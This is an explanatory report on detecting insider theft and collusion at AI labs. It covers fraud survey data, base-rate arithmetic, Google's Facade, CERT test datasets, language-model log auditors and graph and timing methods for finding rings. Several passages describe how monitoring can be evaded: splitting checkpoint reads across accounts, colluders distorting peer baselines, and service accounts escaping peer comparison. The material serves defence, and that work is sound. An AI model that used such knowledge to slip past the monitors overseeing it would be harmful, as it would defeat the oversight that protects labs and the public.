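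Losses rose faster than the number of thieves. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. If the typical case in the last category involved exactly three people, that is $108,000 each, almost twice what a lone fraudster took. ACFE thinks this is partly because people who work together can get round controls more easily. It may also be that large thefts need more people. The median fraud lasted 12 months however many people took part, so groups did not take more by lasting longer. Groups of three or more took about $27,000 a month, almost six times the $4,600 a month taken by a lone fraudster.

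At the median, schemes with more people lasted as long as those with fewer, even though they had more people who might talk and involved larger sums that might attract attention. This gives little support to the idea that larger conspiracies are exposed sooner.

Tips exposed 43 percent of all frauds in the survey, whether they involved one perpetrator or several. Internal audits caught 15 percent, management review 13 percent, and automated transaction monitoring only a few percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and vendors. The frauds caught by monitoring were shorter, lasting about seven months, but this may be because software is good at finding the kinds of fraud that show up early.

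These figures need several corrections before anyone applies them to a lab. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had worked on. If groups steal more than individuals, the largest cases will involve groups more often than ordinary ones do, so 49 percent probably overstates how often fraudsters collude. Only 48 percent of the accomplices were other employees, and most of the rest were vendors or customers. The median loss was $200,000 when the accomplices were colleagues, less than when they were customers or vendors. Corruption featured in 45 percent of the cases, and some forms of it, such as bribery, always require two parties.

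Information theft also differs from fraud in ways that affect detection. Embezzlement leaves money missing, so eventually an account fails to balance or a supplier complains about an unpaid bill, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place. Customers and vendors, who supply about a third of fraud tips, would seldom notice that a lab's secrets had leaked. Fraud usually goes on for months, which gives colleagues time to notice signs such as a new car, whereas someone could copy a set of weights once and leave. Few of ACFE's cases came from work like a lab's. The survey has loss figures for 91 technology companies and for only 15 perpetrators in research and development.

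Tips are probably useful here too. Herbig and Wiskoff found that reports from co-workers led to some arrests for espionage, while co-workers' reluctance to report allowed other spies to continue. Relatives can also provide tips, as Barbara Walker did.

### Why known groups are a biased sample

These collections include only thieves who were caught. Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than 0.001 percent of people with access to classified information ever commit treason, but they could count only those whom the government had charged. They also suspected that the KGB had tried to recruit far more people through friendship than the number who gave in and were caught. Failed recruitment attempts are seldom recorded, so known cases cannot be used to estimate how often employees refuse.

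Governments and companies also decide which of the cases they discover become public. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in published spy cases in the 1980s to a change in prosecution policy and to new laws, one of which protects classified information at trial. Other cases remain in classified government records. Companies also keep cases private. In ACFE's survey, victims did not refer 46 percent of cases to law enforcement, and 35 percent of those victims gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Referrals fell from 69 percent of cases in 2008 to 54 percent in 2026.

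The bias could make groups look more or less common than they are. One confession can expose a whole ring, as Gold's and Greenglass's did, while a lone thief has no partner who could confess. But investigators who catch one member and never find the second will record the case as the work of a lone thief. If Hall had been the only source at Los Alamos besides Fuchs, the trials of the 1950s would have made it look as if Fuchs acted alone.

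The share of known thefts that involve groups depends on how often groups are exposed compared with lone thieves. Suppose, using invented rates, that groups commit 30 percent of thefts and that a company exposes 30 percent of lone thieves. If it exposes 60 percent of groups, they will make up 46 percent of the known cases. If it exposes only 15 percent of them as groups, they will make up 18 percent. Nobody has measured the real rates, so a lab cannot infer from any of these surveys what share of its own thefts involve collusion.

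## How does software detect a single insider, and why are most alarms false?

A lab often cannot know whether a theft involves one employee or several until it has caught someone, so detection usually starts with individuals. Behaviour analytics software gives security staff a list of the employees whose activity differs most from their usual behaviour or from that of people in similar jobs. Some detectors find most of the thieves in a test, but honest employees outnumber thieves so heavily that even if the software wrongly flags only a small share of them, most people on the list are innocent.

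### From logs to an analyst

A detector works from logs, the records that computers and door readers keep of what people do. The most useful logs for catching theft cover file reads, transfers between machines, logins, badge entries and approvals. Companies usually combine these in a SIEM (security information and event management system), because some discrepancies show up only when software compares two logs. For example, badge records showed Linwei Ding in Google's office while he was in China, and comparing them with the locations of his logins might have revealed the discrepancy. Privacy and employment laws limit which records a company may keep and combine.

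The software then needs a baseline, meaning a measure of what is normal. The simplest kind is a running average of one person's own activity. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, updated the average at each time step by this rule:

new average = 0.08 × latest count + 0.92 × old average

The score is the gap between the current count and the average, divided by the usual spread. If an engineer normally opens 40 files a day, give or take 10, and opens 90 today, the score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5.

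A personal baseline produces an alarm whenever someone changes projects, so many detectors also compare people with their peers. Google has done this since 2018 with a system called Facade (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). It uses logs of who opened which documents, database tables and internal websites, but not their contents. Facade identifies each employee's peers from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budget units, and describes each item by the people who have opened it before. Neural networks turn the employee's peers and the item's past readers into two lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists is the anomaly score.

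Google has too few known thefts to train such a system on real examples. Facade's designers therefore made artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's action with a different employee's peers, and trained the networks to tell these mismatches from real events. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, this training ranks events by their lift:

lift = P(peers and action together) / (P(peers) × P(action))

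Lift is how many times more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. Here, a low lift means that people in this position open this file much less often than employees overall do. Opening a file with few readers is therefore not suspicious in itself, and an employee does not score highly just for having an unusual job.

One odd event seldom justifies an investigation, so Facade also scores everything a person did over the previous seven days. It groups similar actions and adds up the highest score from each group. Without the grouping, loading a web page that sends a hundred automatic requests could make someone look a hundred times as suspicious.

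An analyst then reviews the alerts, starting with the highest scores, and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new assignment or a request from a manager. The analyst either closes the alert or passes it on for a full inquiry. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct. A day can score highly because it is unusual for that employee, because the employee differs from the people in the training data, or because some entries are hard to predict.

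### Signals of weight theft

Four signals deserve particular attention when a lab wants to protect its weights:

- a person's account reads every part of a checkpoint (a saved version of a model);
- a new copy of the weights appears somewhere the lab has not approved;
- far more data than usual leaves a server or the network;
- someone opens the weights when no training run, deployment or work order explains it.

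All four signals can have innocent causes. An operations engineer who sets up a model in a new data centre may produce the first three in one afternoon. The fourth can separate this engineer from a thief, but only if the lab keeps accurate records of who is supposed to be doing what.

A lab can turn these signals into fixed rules instead of waiting for software to learn them. Kantchelian and colleagues write that rules work very well against behaviour that a security team already knows about, although nobody can write rules for every new kind of theft. They rate detectors that measure volume less highly, because these tend to detect only large thefts, after the fact, and miss the theft of one valuable document. This objection is weaker for model weights, which are large, than for small files like the ones Ding took.

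Peer baselines are also hard to apply to weights because programs often read weights on an employee's behalf, using service accounts that belong to no single person. Facade cannot properly assess service accounts or AI agents, because they have no meetings or managers from which to identify their peers. To use a peer baseline, a lab would first have to link each automated job to the employee who started it.

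### The base-rate problem

Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, two of whom are thieves. Its detector flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of innocent people. On average it will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 thieves and 3,998 × 0.01 ≈ 40 innocent employees. So only 1.8 of about 42 alarms, or 4 percent, are correct.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer:

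P(thief | alarm) = P(alarm | thief) × P(thief) / P(alarm)

= (0.9 × 0.0005) / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.043

The figure 0.0005 is the base rate, two thieves in 4,000 people. A false positive rate of 1 percent means that the detector flags 1 percent of innocent people, not that 1 percent of alarms are false. This lab has almost 2,000 innocent people for each thief.

Catching every thief would barely improve the result, since only two of 42 alarms would then be right. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 0.045 percent of innocent staff. The period the rate covers also matters, because flagging 1 percent of innocent staff every day would produce 40 false alarms a day, or 10,000 in a year of 250 working days.

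A lab can also require a second signal before anyone acts. The table assumes that the second signal is as accurate as the first.

| What triggers an alarm | Thieves flagged, of 2 | Innocent staff flagged, of 3,998 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 40 | 4% |
| Two independent signals | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Two signals, when half the innocent people who trigger the first also trigger the second | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |

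Requiring two independent signals before raising an alarm increases the share of correct alarms from 4 to 80 percent, but it also increases the chance of missing a given thief from 10 to 19 percent. Most of the benefit disappears if both signals respond to the same innocent activity. For example, an engineer setting up a data centre reads whole checkpoints and also generates heavy outbound traffic. The absence of a work order is a better second signal, because the engineer would normally have one.

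### Tests on simulated companies

Companies seldom publish logs that contain real thefts, so researchers often test detectors on invented logs. The best-known set comes from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre that also collects insider cases. The set grew out of ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in the early 2010s. ADAMS aimed to search very large collections of records for signs that a trusted person was becoming a threat. CERT's data let researchers test detectors without exposing real employees' records.

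One widely used release, r4.2, simulates 17 months of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious. Of its nearly 33 million log entries, 7,316 are malicious (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Audit-LLM*). Another release, r6.2, has about 4,000 employees, only five of whom are malicious.

Detectors score better on this data than they would in a real company, for two main reasons. First, Kantchelian and colleagues point out that CERT's creators generated innocent behaviour by random sampling, which makes it far more predictable than the behaviour of people in a large company. A detector that rarely flags simulated employees may flag real ones much more often. Second, 7 percent of employees in r4.2 are malicious, a base rate 140 times that of the example lab. The imaginary detector whose alarms were right 4 percent of the time at the lab would be right 87 percent of the time on r4.2.

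Both effects could mislead someone who reads only the headline results of *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025). Elbasheer and Akinfaderin trained a transformer on the activity of innocent CERT employees. The model received 35 features for each work session, many of them counts of particular events, and learned to reproduce the sequence. Another algorithm then flagged a person if the model's error in reproducing their activity was large enough.

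In their largest test, 174 of 384 people were malicious. One version of the detector found 99 percent of them, and 94 percent of its alarms were right. In another test only five of 125 people were malicious. The detector found all five, but just 33 to 42 percent of its alarms were right, depending on the final algorithm. With two thieves among 4,000 staff, the rates from the largest test would give about 228 false alarms, and fewer than 1 percent of all alarms would be right. (The false positive rate in that test was 5.7 percent. The paper's comparison with other detectors prints it as 0.0571 percent, a hundred times too low.)

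The transformer also contributed less than the title suggests. An autoencoder, an older kind of network that also learns to reproduce its input, did about as well overall when given the same sequences, and it flagged only 1.4 percent of innocent people. Much of the gain came from presenting each employee's sessions in order.

Kausar and colleagues built a simulated company instead, in a January 2026 study revised in September. The company had 42 people, eight of them malicious, and they ran the simulation ten times. The first version of the detection system used rules, personal baselines and thresholds. The next version added "cognitive" evidence, from a module that estimates a person's goal from their actions, and communication evidence, from the content and style of emails.

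They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious people the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Actor-level F1 counts people, so a system gets no extra credit for flagging the same thief more than once. A perfect score is 1. The added evidence raised the score from 0.567 to 0.774, with recall rising from 95 to 100 percent and precision from 41 to 63 percent.

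This is an improvement within the simulation, but it did not reduce the analysts' work. Confirmed false alarms rose from 33.7 to 49.3 per run. The averages imply the new version flagged about five innocent people instead of 11, but produced many more alarms about each. Kausar and colleagues also never tested the goal-guessing module on its own, so they could not separate its effect from that of the email analysis.

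A further version applied the second-signal idea, confirming an alarm only when at least two kinds of evidence supported it. False alarms fell to 0.2 per run, but the system missed more thieves, with recall of 84 percent, and took an average of 53 time steps to confirm one, up from 16. The last version, which used email software trained on messages from the energy company Enron, had no confirmed false alarms but took 83 steps. The delay figures may be unreliable, because the average longest delay for this version is 256 steps and a run is supposed to last only 240. Such delays may be too long to stop a quick theft of weights. For high-risk actions, Kausar and colleagues recommend blocking the action immediately or requiring an extra identity check while the evidence accumulates.

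The same approach scored lower on part of CERT r4.2, with an F1 of 0.675, although it cut false alarms from about 80 a day to six. CERT is synthetic, so this was a test on a second simulation, although Kausar and colleagues call CERT a real enterprise dataset in one passage. They also tried the Enron email classifier on invented messages from a different kind of workplace, and it flagged none of them at one threshold and all of them at another. It worked only after retraining on messages from that kind of workplace, which suggests that a lab could not buy a finished detector and rely on its published scores. Their experiments did not include real analysts, thieves who adapt to the detector over a long period, or large-scale collusion.

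### A trial on Google's own records

Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on real activity at Google, which has more than 100,000 full-time employees. Fifteen employees volunteered to act as thieves for two weeks under supervision, using their normal accounts to look for sensitive material outside their own area of work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers removed no data from the company. Investigators later matched the volunteers' reports to 980 events in the logs.

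Reviewing single events was impractical because analysts would have had to examine one event in 10,000, which at Google means thousands a day, to find traces of attacks on three of the four targets. Ranking people worked better. With ten audits a day, analysts would have identified three or four of the 15 volunteers, assuming they recognised every attacker they audited.

Ten audits a day come to 100 to 140 over two weeks, depending on whether analysts work weekends. If three or four of those audits reach a volunteer, about 2 to 4 percent are right. This is close to the result for the imaginary lab, even though Facade would flag fewer than 0.01 percent of Google's workforce each day. The very low false positive rate keeps the number of alarms manageable, but it also means missing most of the attackers.

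A smaller company can audit a larger share of its staff. Ten audits a day would cover 0.25 percent of a 4,000-person lab, at least 25 times the share at Google. It is unknown whether the lab would catch more thieves, because Facade would also have less activity from which to learn who normally works on what.

The trial's volunteers were also easier to detect than some real thieves. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) recounts an older distinction between masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and traitors, who misuse their own. Facade can detect a traitor who goes looking in other teams' files, as the volunteers did. Kantchelian and colleagues say it is unsuitable for detecting a traitor who takes sensitive files directly relevant to their own job, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Ding may be an example. Facade was already running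 when he began uploading files about the data centres he worked with, but no public account includes the score it gave him. At an AI lab, opening the weights looks most normal for the training engineers who can copy them.

Facade also discards some high-scoring events when several employees with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time. This greatly reduced false alarms about internal websites, but it relies on the assumption that several insiders are much harder to corrupt than one, which collusion undermines. The volunteers were allowed to work together, but Kantchelian and colleagues did not report separate results for those who did.

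### Language models that read logs

A language model can read an unfamiliar log entry and explain in words why it looks odd, which older detectors do badly. *Audit-LLM* divided the work among several copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. One copy broke the task into smaller checks, another wrote tools to carry them out, and two more judged the case separately and then debated their verdicts. On two CERT releases, the system flagged 3.7 and 3.9 percent of innocent cases. If the same rate applied to people, it would flag roughly 150 innocent employees at the example lab.

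Song and colleagues also ran the system for five days on 21 computers in daily use, and it detected all four kinds of attack they staged. The attacks were hacking techniques, such as guessing passwords and intercepting network traffic, rather than misuse of permissions someone already had. They did not report how many false alarms the system raised in those five days.

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, in which several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. Models that did better in earlier tests have more weight in the vote. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, report that the system reduced manual log review by about 90 percent. That would be valuable to any security team, but it does not measure how many thefts the system finds, since a detector that approved every entry would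 reduce review even more.

It may be more practical to use the language model only to recheck entries that another detector has flagged. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes one such system, LogRAG. The recheck resembles the second signal in the base-rate calculation, but both checks use the same log entry, so their mistakes may not be independent.

Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten language models on 2,904 invented records, 96.4 percent of which were noise. Some cases required a model to connect events over several days or to notice that an expected event was missing, such as activity after a login. The models performed similarly at sorting records for review but fell into two distinct groups when giving a verdict. Even so, about one record in 28 mattered, a much higher share than in CERT r4.2, where about one in 4,500 is malicious.

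Angdembay examined what such a detector measures by writing each simulated CERT employee's day as text and training a language model on workers with no recorded misuse. The text included the employee's profile, such as department and personality, as well as their activity. The anomaly score was how badly the model predicted the text. When the score covered all of the text, it ranked a malicious insider's days of misuse above the same person's normal days 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the score covered only the activity, the figure rose to 85 percent, because part of the original score had reflected the employee's profile.

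He also tested explanations based on patterns inside the model that were more active on malicious days. Removing the patterns made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but the effect was no greater on malicious days than on comparable normal ones. The patterns therefore helped the model predict behaviour but were not specific to misuse. An analyst who receives such an explanation with an alarm still has to check what the employee did.

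## How can records reveal people who are acting together?

Software that scores employees one at a time can miss a theft split among several of them. Their records may still connect them, because accomplices often handle the same files, approve each other's requests or act within minutes of one another. Honest colleagues do all of this too, so a search for groups needs a good estimate of how often two people's work would coincide if neither were stealing. It can also produce many more false alarms than a search for individuals, since a company has far more pairs of employees than employees.

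### Why individual scores miss a group

An engineer who normally opens 40 files a day, give or take 10, scores 5 for opening 90, because the 50 extra files are five times the usual variation. If five such engineers split the extra files, each opens 50 and scores 1, which is ordinary for a busy day. Fixed rules can also miss activity that is split between accounts. An alarm that goes off when one account reads every part of a checkpoint will not go off when several accounts read a few parts each.

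Colluders in one team also distort the peer baseline. Suppose five members of a team of ten open 90 files a day while the other five open about 40. For each of the five who open 90, the other nine members average 62 files with a spread of about 27, so the software gives that person a score of 1 instead of 5. A baseline that uses the median (the middle value) is distorted less, but only while fewer than half of the peers are involved.

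The first remedy is to total activity by asset as well as by person. If the five engineers' daily counts vary independently, their combined count is normally 200 with a spread of 10 × √5, or about 22, so the 50 extra files give a score of 2.2. In general, if one thief working alone would score s, then k thieves who split the work equally score s/k each, but s/√k when the software adds their counts together.

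The total read from an asset across all accounts is more revealing when people seldom use that asset. Suppose staff normally open two or three parts of an old checkpoint in a week, and one week four accounts together read all 100 parts. None of the four has read the whole model, but the checkpoint's total leaves little doubt that somebody could now have a full copy. A lab can keep similar totals for destinations, such as a storage folder that receives files from several people. These totals have to include service accounts, or they will miss reads by automated jobs. They don't establish who was cooperating, since three of the four accounts may belong to people doing their jobs.

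### Support, confidence and lift

Association analysis means searching records for people, files and events that occur together more often than chance or job duties explain. Retailers use the same mathematics to find products that customers buy together. The method has three basic measures, which are easiest to see in an example.

Suppose a lab's staff make 10,000 requests a year to transfer sensitive files. Ben approves 500 of them, or 5 percent. Anna makes 100 requests, and Ben approves 40 of those.

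support = Anna's requests approved by Ben / all requests = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

confidence = Anna's requests approved by Ben / Anna's requests = 40 / 100 = 40%

lift = confidence / Ben's share of all approvals = 40% / 5% = 8

If Ben's approvals didn't depend on who was asking, he would have handled about five of Anna's requests, give or take about 2. Forty is far too many to be luck. But lift alone can mislead when the numbers are small. If Anna had made only two requests and Ben had approved both, the lift would be 20, although this would happen by chance once in 400 times. Analysts therefore set a minimum support, or calculate how likely the count is to occur by chance, before they pay attention to a high lift.

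Ruling out luck does not make Anna and Ben thieves. They may have a high lift because:

- they belong to the same team, and Ben approves most of its requests;
- they work the same shift, when few other approvers are available;
- Anna's work needs an approver with Ben's technical knowledge;
- Ben answers quickly, so people who are in a hurry go to him.

An analyst can adjust for such explanations by calculating the expected number separately for each situation. Suppose 80 of Anna's requests came at night.

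| Shift | All requests | Approved by Ben | Anna's requests | Expected from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 80 | 36 |
| Day | 9,000 | 50 (0.6%) | 20 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 100 | about 36 |

The expected number rises from five to 36 and the lift falls from 8 to 1.1, which leaves nothing unusual to explain. In a small team, the analyst should leave out Anna's requests when calculating Ben's usual share, because a pair who deal mostly with each other would otherwise raise their own baseline.

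Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If Anna asked to move to nights in order to reach Ben, the shared shift is part of the plan, and the adjustment hides it. It is safer to adjust for things that the pair did not choose, such as a rota drawn up by a manager, and to examine their own choices separately. (A system that picks approvers at random avoids much of this difficulty, because everyone's expected share is known in advance.)

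Lift also does not reveal an approver who is careless with everyone. If Ben approves whatever reaches him, he may approve no larger a share of Anna's requests than of anyone else's, even though his carelessness weakens the control.

### Thousands of innocent pairs

Two hundred people form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. A test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in a thousand would flag about 20 of them. The same people form 1,313,400 possible trios, and at the same error rate the test would flag about 1,300. This is the multiple-comparison problem, in which checking more groups produces more false alarms. It adds to the base-rate problem, which arises because nearly all of the pairs are honest.

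A lab can reduce the number of comparisons by limiting access to the weights. RAND's benchmark allows 20 people to copy them. Those people form only 190 pairs, so an error rate of one in a thousand per pair would give a false alarm in about one search out of five.

Another approach is to require stronger evidence as the number of pairs grows. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 10 percent, an analyst can divide 10 percent by the 19,900 pairs and flag only those whose result would arise by chance less than about five times in a million. This rule misses many real links. False-discovery control finds more of them because it allows a few false flags, while limiting the average share of flagged pairs that are flukes.

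The most common procedure is named after the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. The analyst first calculates, for each pair, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, then ranks the pairs from the lowest probability to the highest. Each rank has its own limit:

limit = (rank / number of pairs) × tolerated share of false flags

The analyst finds the last pair in the ranking that is under its limit, then flags that pair and every pair ranked above it. With 19,900 pairs and a tolerated share of 10 percent, the top of the list might look like this:

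| Rank | Probability under chance, per million | Limit, per million | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 300 | 25 | No |

If every later pair is also over its limit, the procedure flags four pairs, while the strict rule would have flagged two. The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right, which again depends on the adjustment for teams and shifts. It also depends on assumptions about how the tests relate to each other, and tests of pairs that include the same person use some of the same records.

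A more basic limit is that a "false" discovery here means one due to chance. Two friends who always review each other's work count as a correct discovery, because the link between them is real. The procedure does not estimate how many of the four pairs are stealing, and usually none of them will be.

Starting from one known suspect avoids most of these comparisons. If the lab has good evidence against Anna, it can compare her with the other 199 people. A test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in a thousand would then flag about 0.2 innocent colleagues on average. Collusion is also more likely between Anna and a colleague than between two people picked at random. In the insider cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University, most of them federal prosecutions, 11.5 percent of the malicious insiders (128 people) had colluded with at least one other insider.

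Searching a suspect's contacts for accomplices becomes less useful with each step away from the suspect. In a group of 200 people where everyone has 15 close colleagues, two steps could cover the whole group, since 15 × 15 = 225. An analyst should therefore require stronger evidence at the second step than at the first, or nearly everyone will become a suspect because of who they know.

### Graphs and dense groups

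A ring of five is hard to find by comparing pairs of employees, because the evidence is spread over ten pairs and may be weak in each. An analyst can consider the group as a whole by using a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the usual design for insider threats, in which the nodes are users, machines, processes and resources, and the links are dated events such as logins and file accesses. A lab could add rooms, devices and approvals. The graph might then link Anna and Ben through a server they both used, a meeting room and a series of approvals, none of which would stand out alone.

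The analyst can derive a simpler co-access graph from this one, linking two people if they opened the same files. Popular files need less weight, because otherwise a file that everyone opens, such as a staff handbook, would link everybody.

Community detection then divides the graph into groups that have more links inside them than chance would produce. One standard measure, modularity, compares each pair's actual links with an expected number:

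expected links = (Anna's links × Ben's links) / (2 × all links in the graph)

If Anna has 20 links, Ben has 30 and the graph has 1,000, the expected number of links between Anna and Ben is (20 × 30) / (2 × 1,000) = 0.3. The software adds up actual minus expected links for all pairs within each group and searches for the division into groups that gives the largest total. In a company, most of the resulting communities will be its teams. The interesting ones cut across the organisation chart, for example by grouping a training engineer, a data-centre technician and a facilities manager who have no project in common.

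A different family of algorithms searches for one unusually dense group and ignores the rest. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed such an algorithm to catch sellers of fake followers and reviews, whose accounts all serve the same customers. It scores a group as follows:

score = total weight of the links inside the group / number of accounts in the group

weight of a link = 1 / log(number of followers of the account followed + 5)

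The algorithm starts with every account, removes the one whose removal leaves the highest score, and repeats this until no accounts remain. It returns the highest-scoring group from any stage. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group's score is at least half the highest possible. They also proved that fake accounts cannot lower their group's score by following celebrities to look normal, because a link's weight depends only on the account followed.

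FRAUDAR's developers ran the algorithm on Twitter data from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It flagged a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68 percent of all possible follows existed. The developers mixed 125 accounts from each side with unflagged accounts, then labelled them all by hand without knowing which were which. In the flagged sample, 57 percent of the followers and 40 percent of the followed accounts seemed fraudulent to them or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25 percent of unflagged accounts with similar follower numbers and 12 percent of random ones.

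This is good evidence that density can expose real fraud, but the group was enormous, and FRAUDAR tends to give larger groups higher scores. If all links had equal weight, 20 people who each opened the same 20 files would score 400 / 40 = 10, while two people who both opened the same two files would score 4 / 4 = 1. An honest team would therefore rank far above a pair of thieves unless the lab first removed the links that people's jobs explain.

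### Actions at the same time

Timing can separate people who merely use the same things from people who coordinate. The expected number of coincidences between two unrelated people is roughly

events by Anna × events by Ben × length of the time window / total time

Suppose that in a working year of 120,000 minutes, Anna starts 20 unusual transfers and Ben switches off a monitoring tool for maintenance 30 times. If the timings were unrelated, the expected number of times a transfer and a switch-off would fall within ten minutes of each other, a 20-minute window, is 20 × 30 × 20 / 120,000 = 0.1. Six such coincidences would need an explanation, which may be innocent, such as a weekly maintenance slot in which both have work to do.

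*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) uses timing to detect fake "Likes" on Facebook, which businesses buy to make their Pages look popular. It searches for groups of at least n users who all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short window. Each Page has its own window, so a group that targets one Page in January and the next in July can still be caught. A looser version also catches users who match on most but not all of the Pages.

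Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly on a network of over a billion users. In February 2013 its staff picked 22 of the groups it had caught at random and investigated them by hand. All 22 had produced Likes by deceitful means, a far better record than any insider detector has shown on real data. But CopyCatch found accounts under common control, not people who had agreed to cooperate. The causes were malicious browser extensions in 13 cases, fake accounts in five, stolen passwords in two, other malware in one and a trick played on users in one. Many of the people in these groups didn't know that their accounts were Liking anything.

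Several other differences make the method hard to transfer to a lab. Beutel and colleagues say false alarms are rare because only a small fraction of the possible Likes exist. Two strangers seldom Like the same five Pages in the same week, but two engineers on a training run may open the same five files every morning. The groups were also large. The real thresholds are secret, but the paper uses 20 users and five Pages within a week as an example. In a test on artificial data with thresholds of 50 users and 25 Pages, a single run had trouble finding attacks of exactly that size but found nearly all the attackers in much larger ones.

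Facebook also benefited from limiting the fraud it did not catch. Under the illustrative thresholds, someone with 1,000 accounts who wanted to promote 100 Pages in the simplest way could add only 5,824 of the 100,000 possible Likes at once, which would ruin a business that sells Likes by the thousand. A similar limit would slow someone removing a weight file in small pieces, but it would not stop two people who need only one large transfer and one approval. Facebook's mistakes also did less harm, because it only removed some of a user's recent Likes and blocked new ones for a month, which is much less serious than accusing an employee of theft.

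### Colleagues who change jobs together

Company logs begin on an employee's first day, but some accomplices have known each other since long before then. Friedland and Jensen (2007), in *Finding Tribes*, tested whether employment records could identify groups with such ties in the American securities industry. The National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated the industry at the time, oversaw more than 600,000 sales representatives. Its staff suspected that groups who moved together from firm to firm committed some of the fraud.

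The researchers had about 4.8 million job records for 2.5 million people, past and present, at 560,000 branch offices. They first listed every pair of people who had worked at the same branch at the same time. There were 2.6 billion such pairs, but only about three million had overlapped in at least three jobs.

Counting shared jobs is a poor measure of closeness, because firms merge and whole offices move. In about 73 percent of branches with fewer than ten employees, at least 90 percent of the staff later worked at the same other branch. Two people could share several employers in this way without ever having spoken. Friedland and Jensen therefore estimated how common each career path was:

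expected number of people = staff ever at A × share of A's staff also at B × share of B's staff also at C, and so on

Here "also" means at the same time or later. In one example adapted from the researchers' data, 4,234 people had worked at the first branch, and the shares for the next three steps were 0.5, 1 and 0.5 percent. Multiplying these gives an expected 0.001 or so people taking this path, so even one would be unusual, and two who overlapped at every stop would be more so. The researchers kept the pairs with the most unusual shared paths and combined pairs that shared a member into "tribes".

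Members of these tribes had higher fraud risk scores than randomly chosen people or other groups with shared employers, and people in the same tribe tended to have similar scores. These differences were statistically significant, but a risk score is not a finding of fraud, and Friedland and Jensen expected many tribes to be harmless friends who had recruited one another. The number of people placed in tribes also depended heavily on the threshold. When they simply counted shared jobs, a minimum of seven put 578 people in tribes, while a minimum of four put 26,152 people in tribes. This work left open how to choose the background model and how sparse data and the number of people affect what a search can find, both of which Friedland (2010) later examined.

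In one respect, this study is closer to a lab's problem than the others, because its subjects were real employees who knew each other. An AI lab could make the same comparison with the work histories of its staff. It would have much less data and would find many innocent matches, because AI researchers often come from the same few universities and companies and recommend former colleagues for jobs. An unusual shared history might help an analyst decide which of two equally strong leads to examine first, but it would be a weak reason to suspect anyone who had done nothing odd.

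### A test with small rings

Conference peer review is a closer match for small-scale collusion. At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and many have also submitted papers of their own. Members of a "collusion ring" deliberately bid for each other's papers so that they can approve them. Some bid from duplicate accounts, but many probably use their own names. They can hide among honest experts who bid for similar papers because they share a speciality.

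Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted artificial rings in two sets of bids. One came from a 2021 conference on software agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers, although the researchers had to reconstruct who had written what. The other had 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers, with artificial bids designed to resemble those of a larger conference. For each test the researchers picked reviewers at random, added bids between them and ran several algorithms, including FRAUDAR. They repeated each setting 50 times and measured the overlap between the people an algorithm named and the true ring:

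overlap = people correctly named / everyone who is in the ring, named by the algorithm, or both

When ten colluders bid for every one of each other's papers, no algorithm averaged more than 31 percent overlap between the people it named and the actual ring. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so an algorithm that names ten people, five of them from a ring of ten, scores 5 / 15, or 33 percent. On the 2021 conference, FRAUDAR did very well once a ring had at least 20 members who made at least 80 percent of the possible bids, but it failed completely to find a ring of 14 that made all of them.

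The algorithms missed rings partly because honest reviewers form dense groups too. In the 2021 data, some groups of five had made 80 percent of the possible bids on each other's papers before the researchers planted any colluders. No algorithm can pick out a ring of that size and density from those bids alone. But the algorithms also missed rings of eight to 12 reviewers that were denser than any honest group of the same size. They were not given the ring's size, so they had to compare a small, dense group with larger, looser ones, and they often picked the wrong one.

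Rings that none of the algorithms detected still got a member assigned to review as many as 30 percent of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24 percent in the other.

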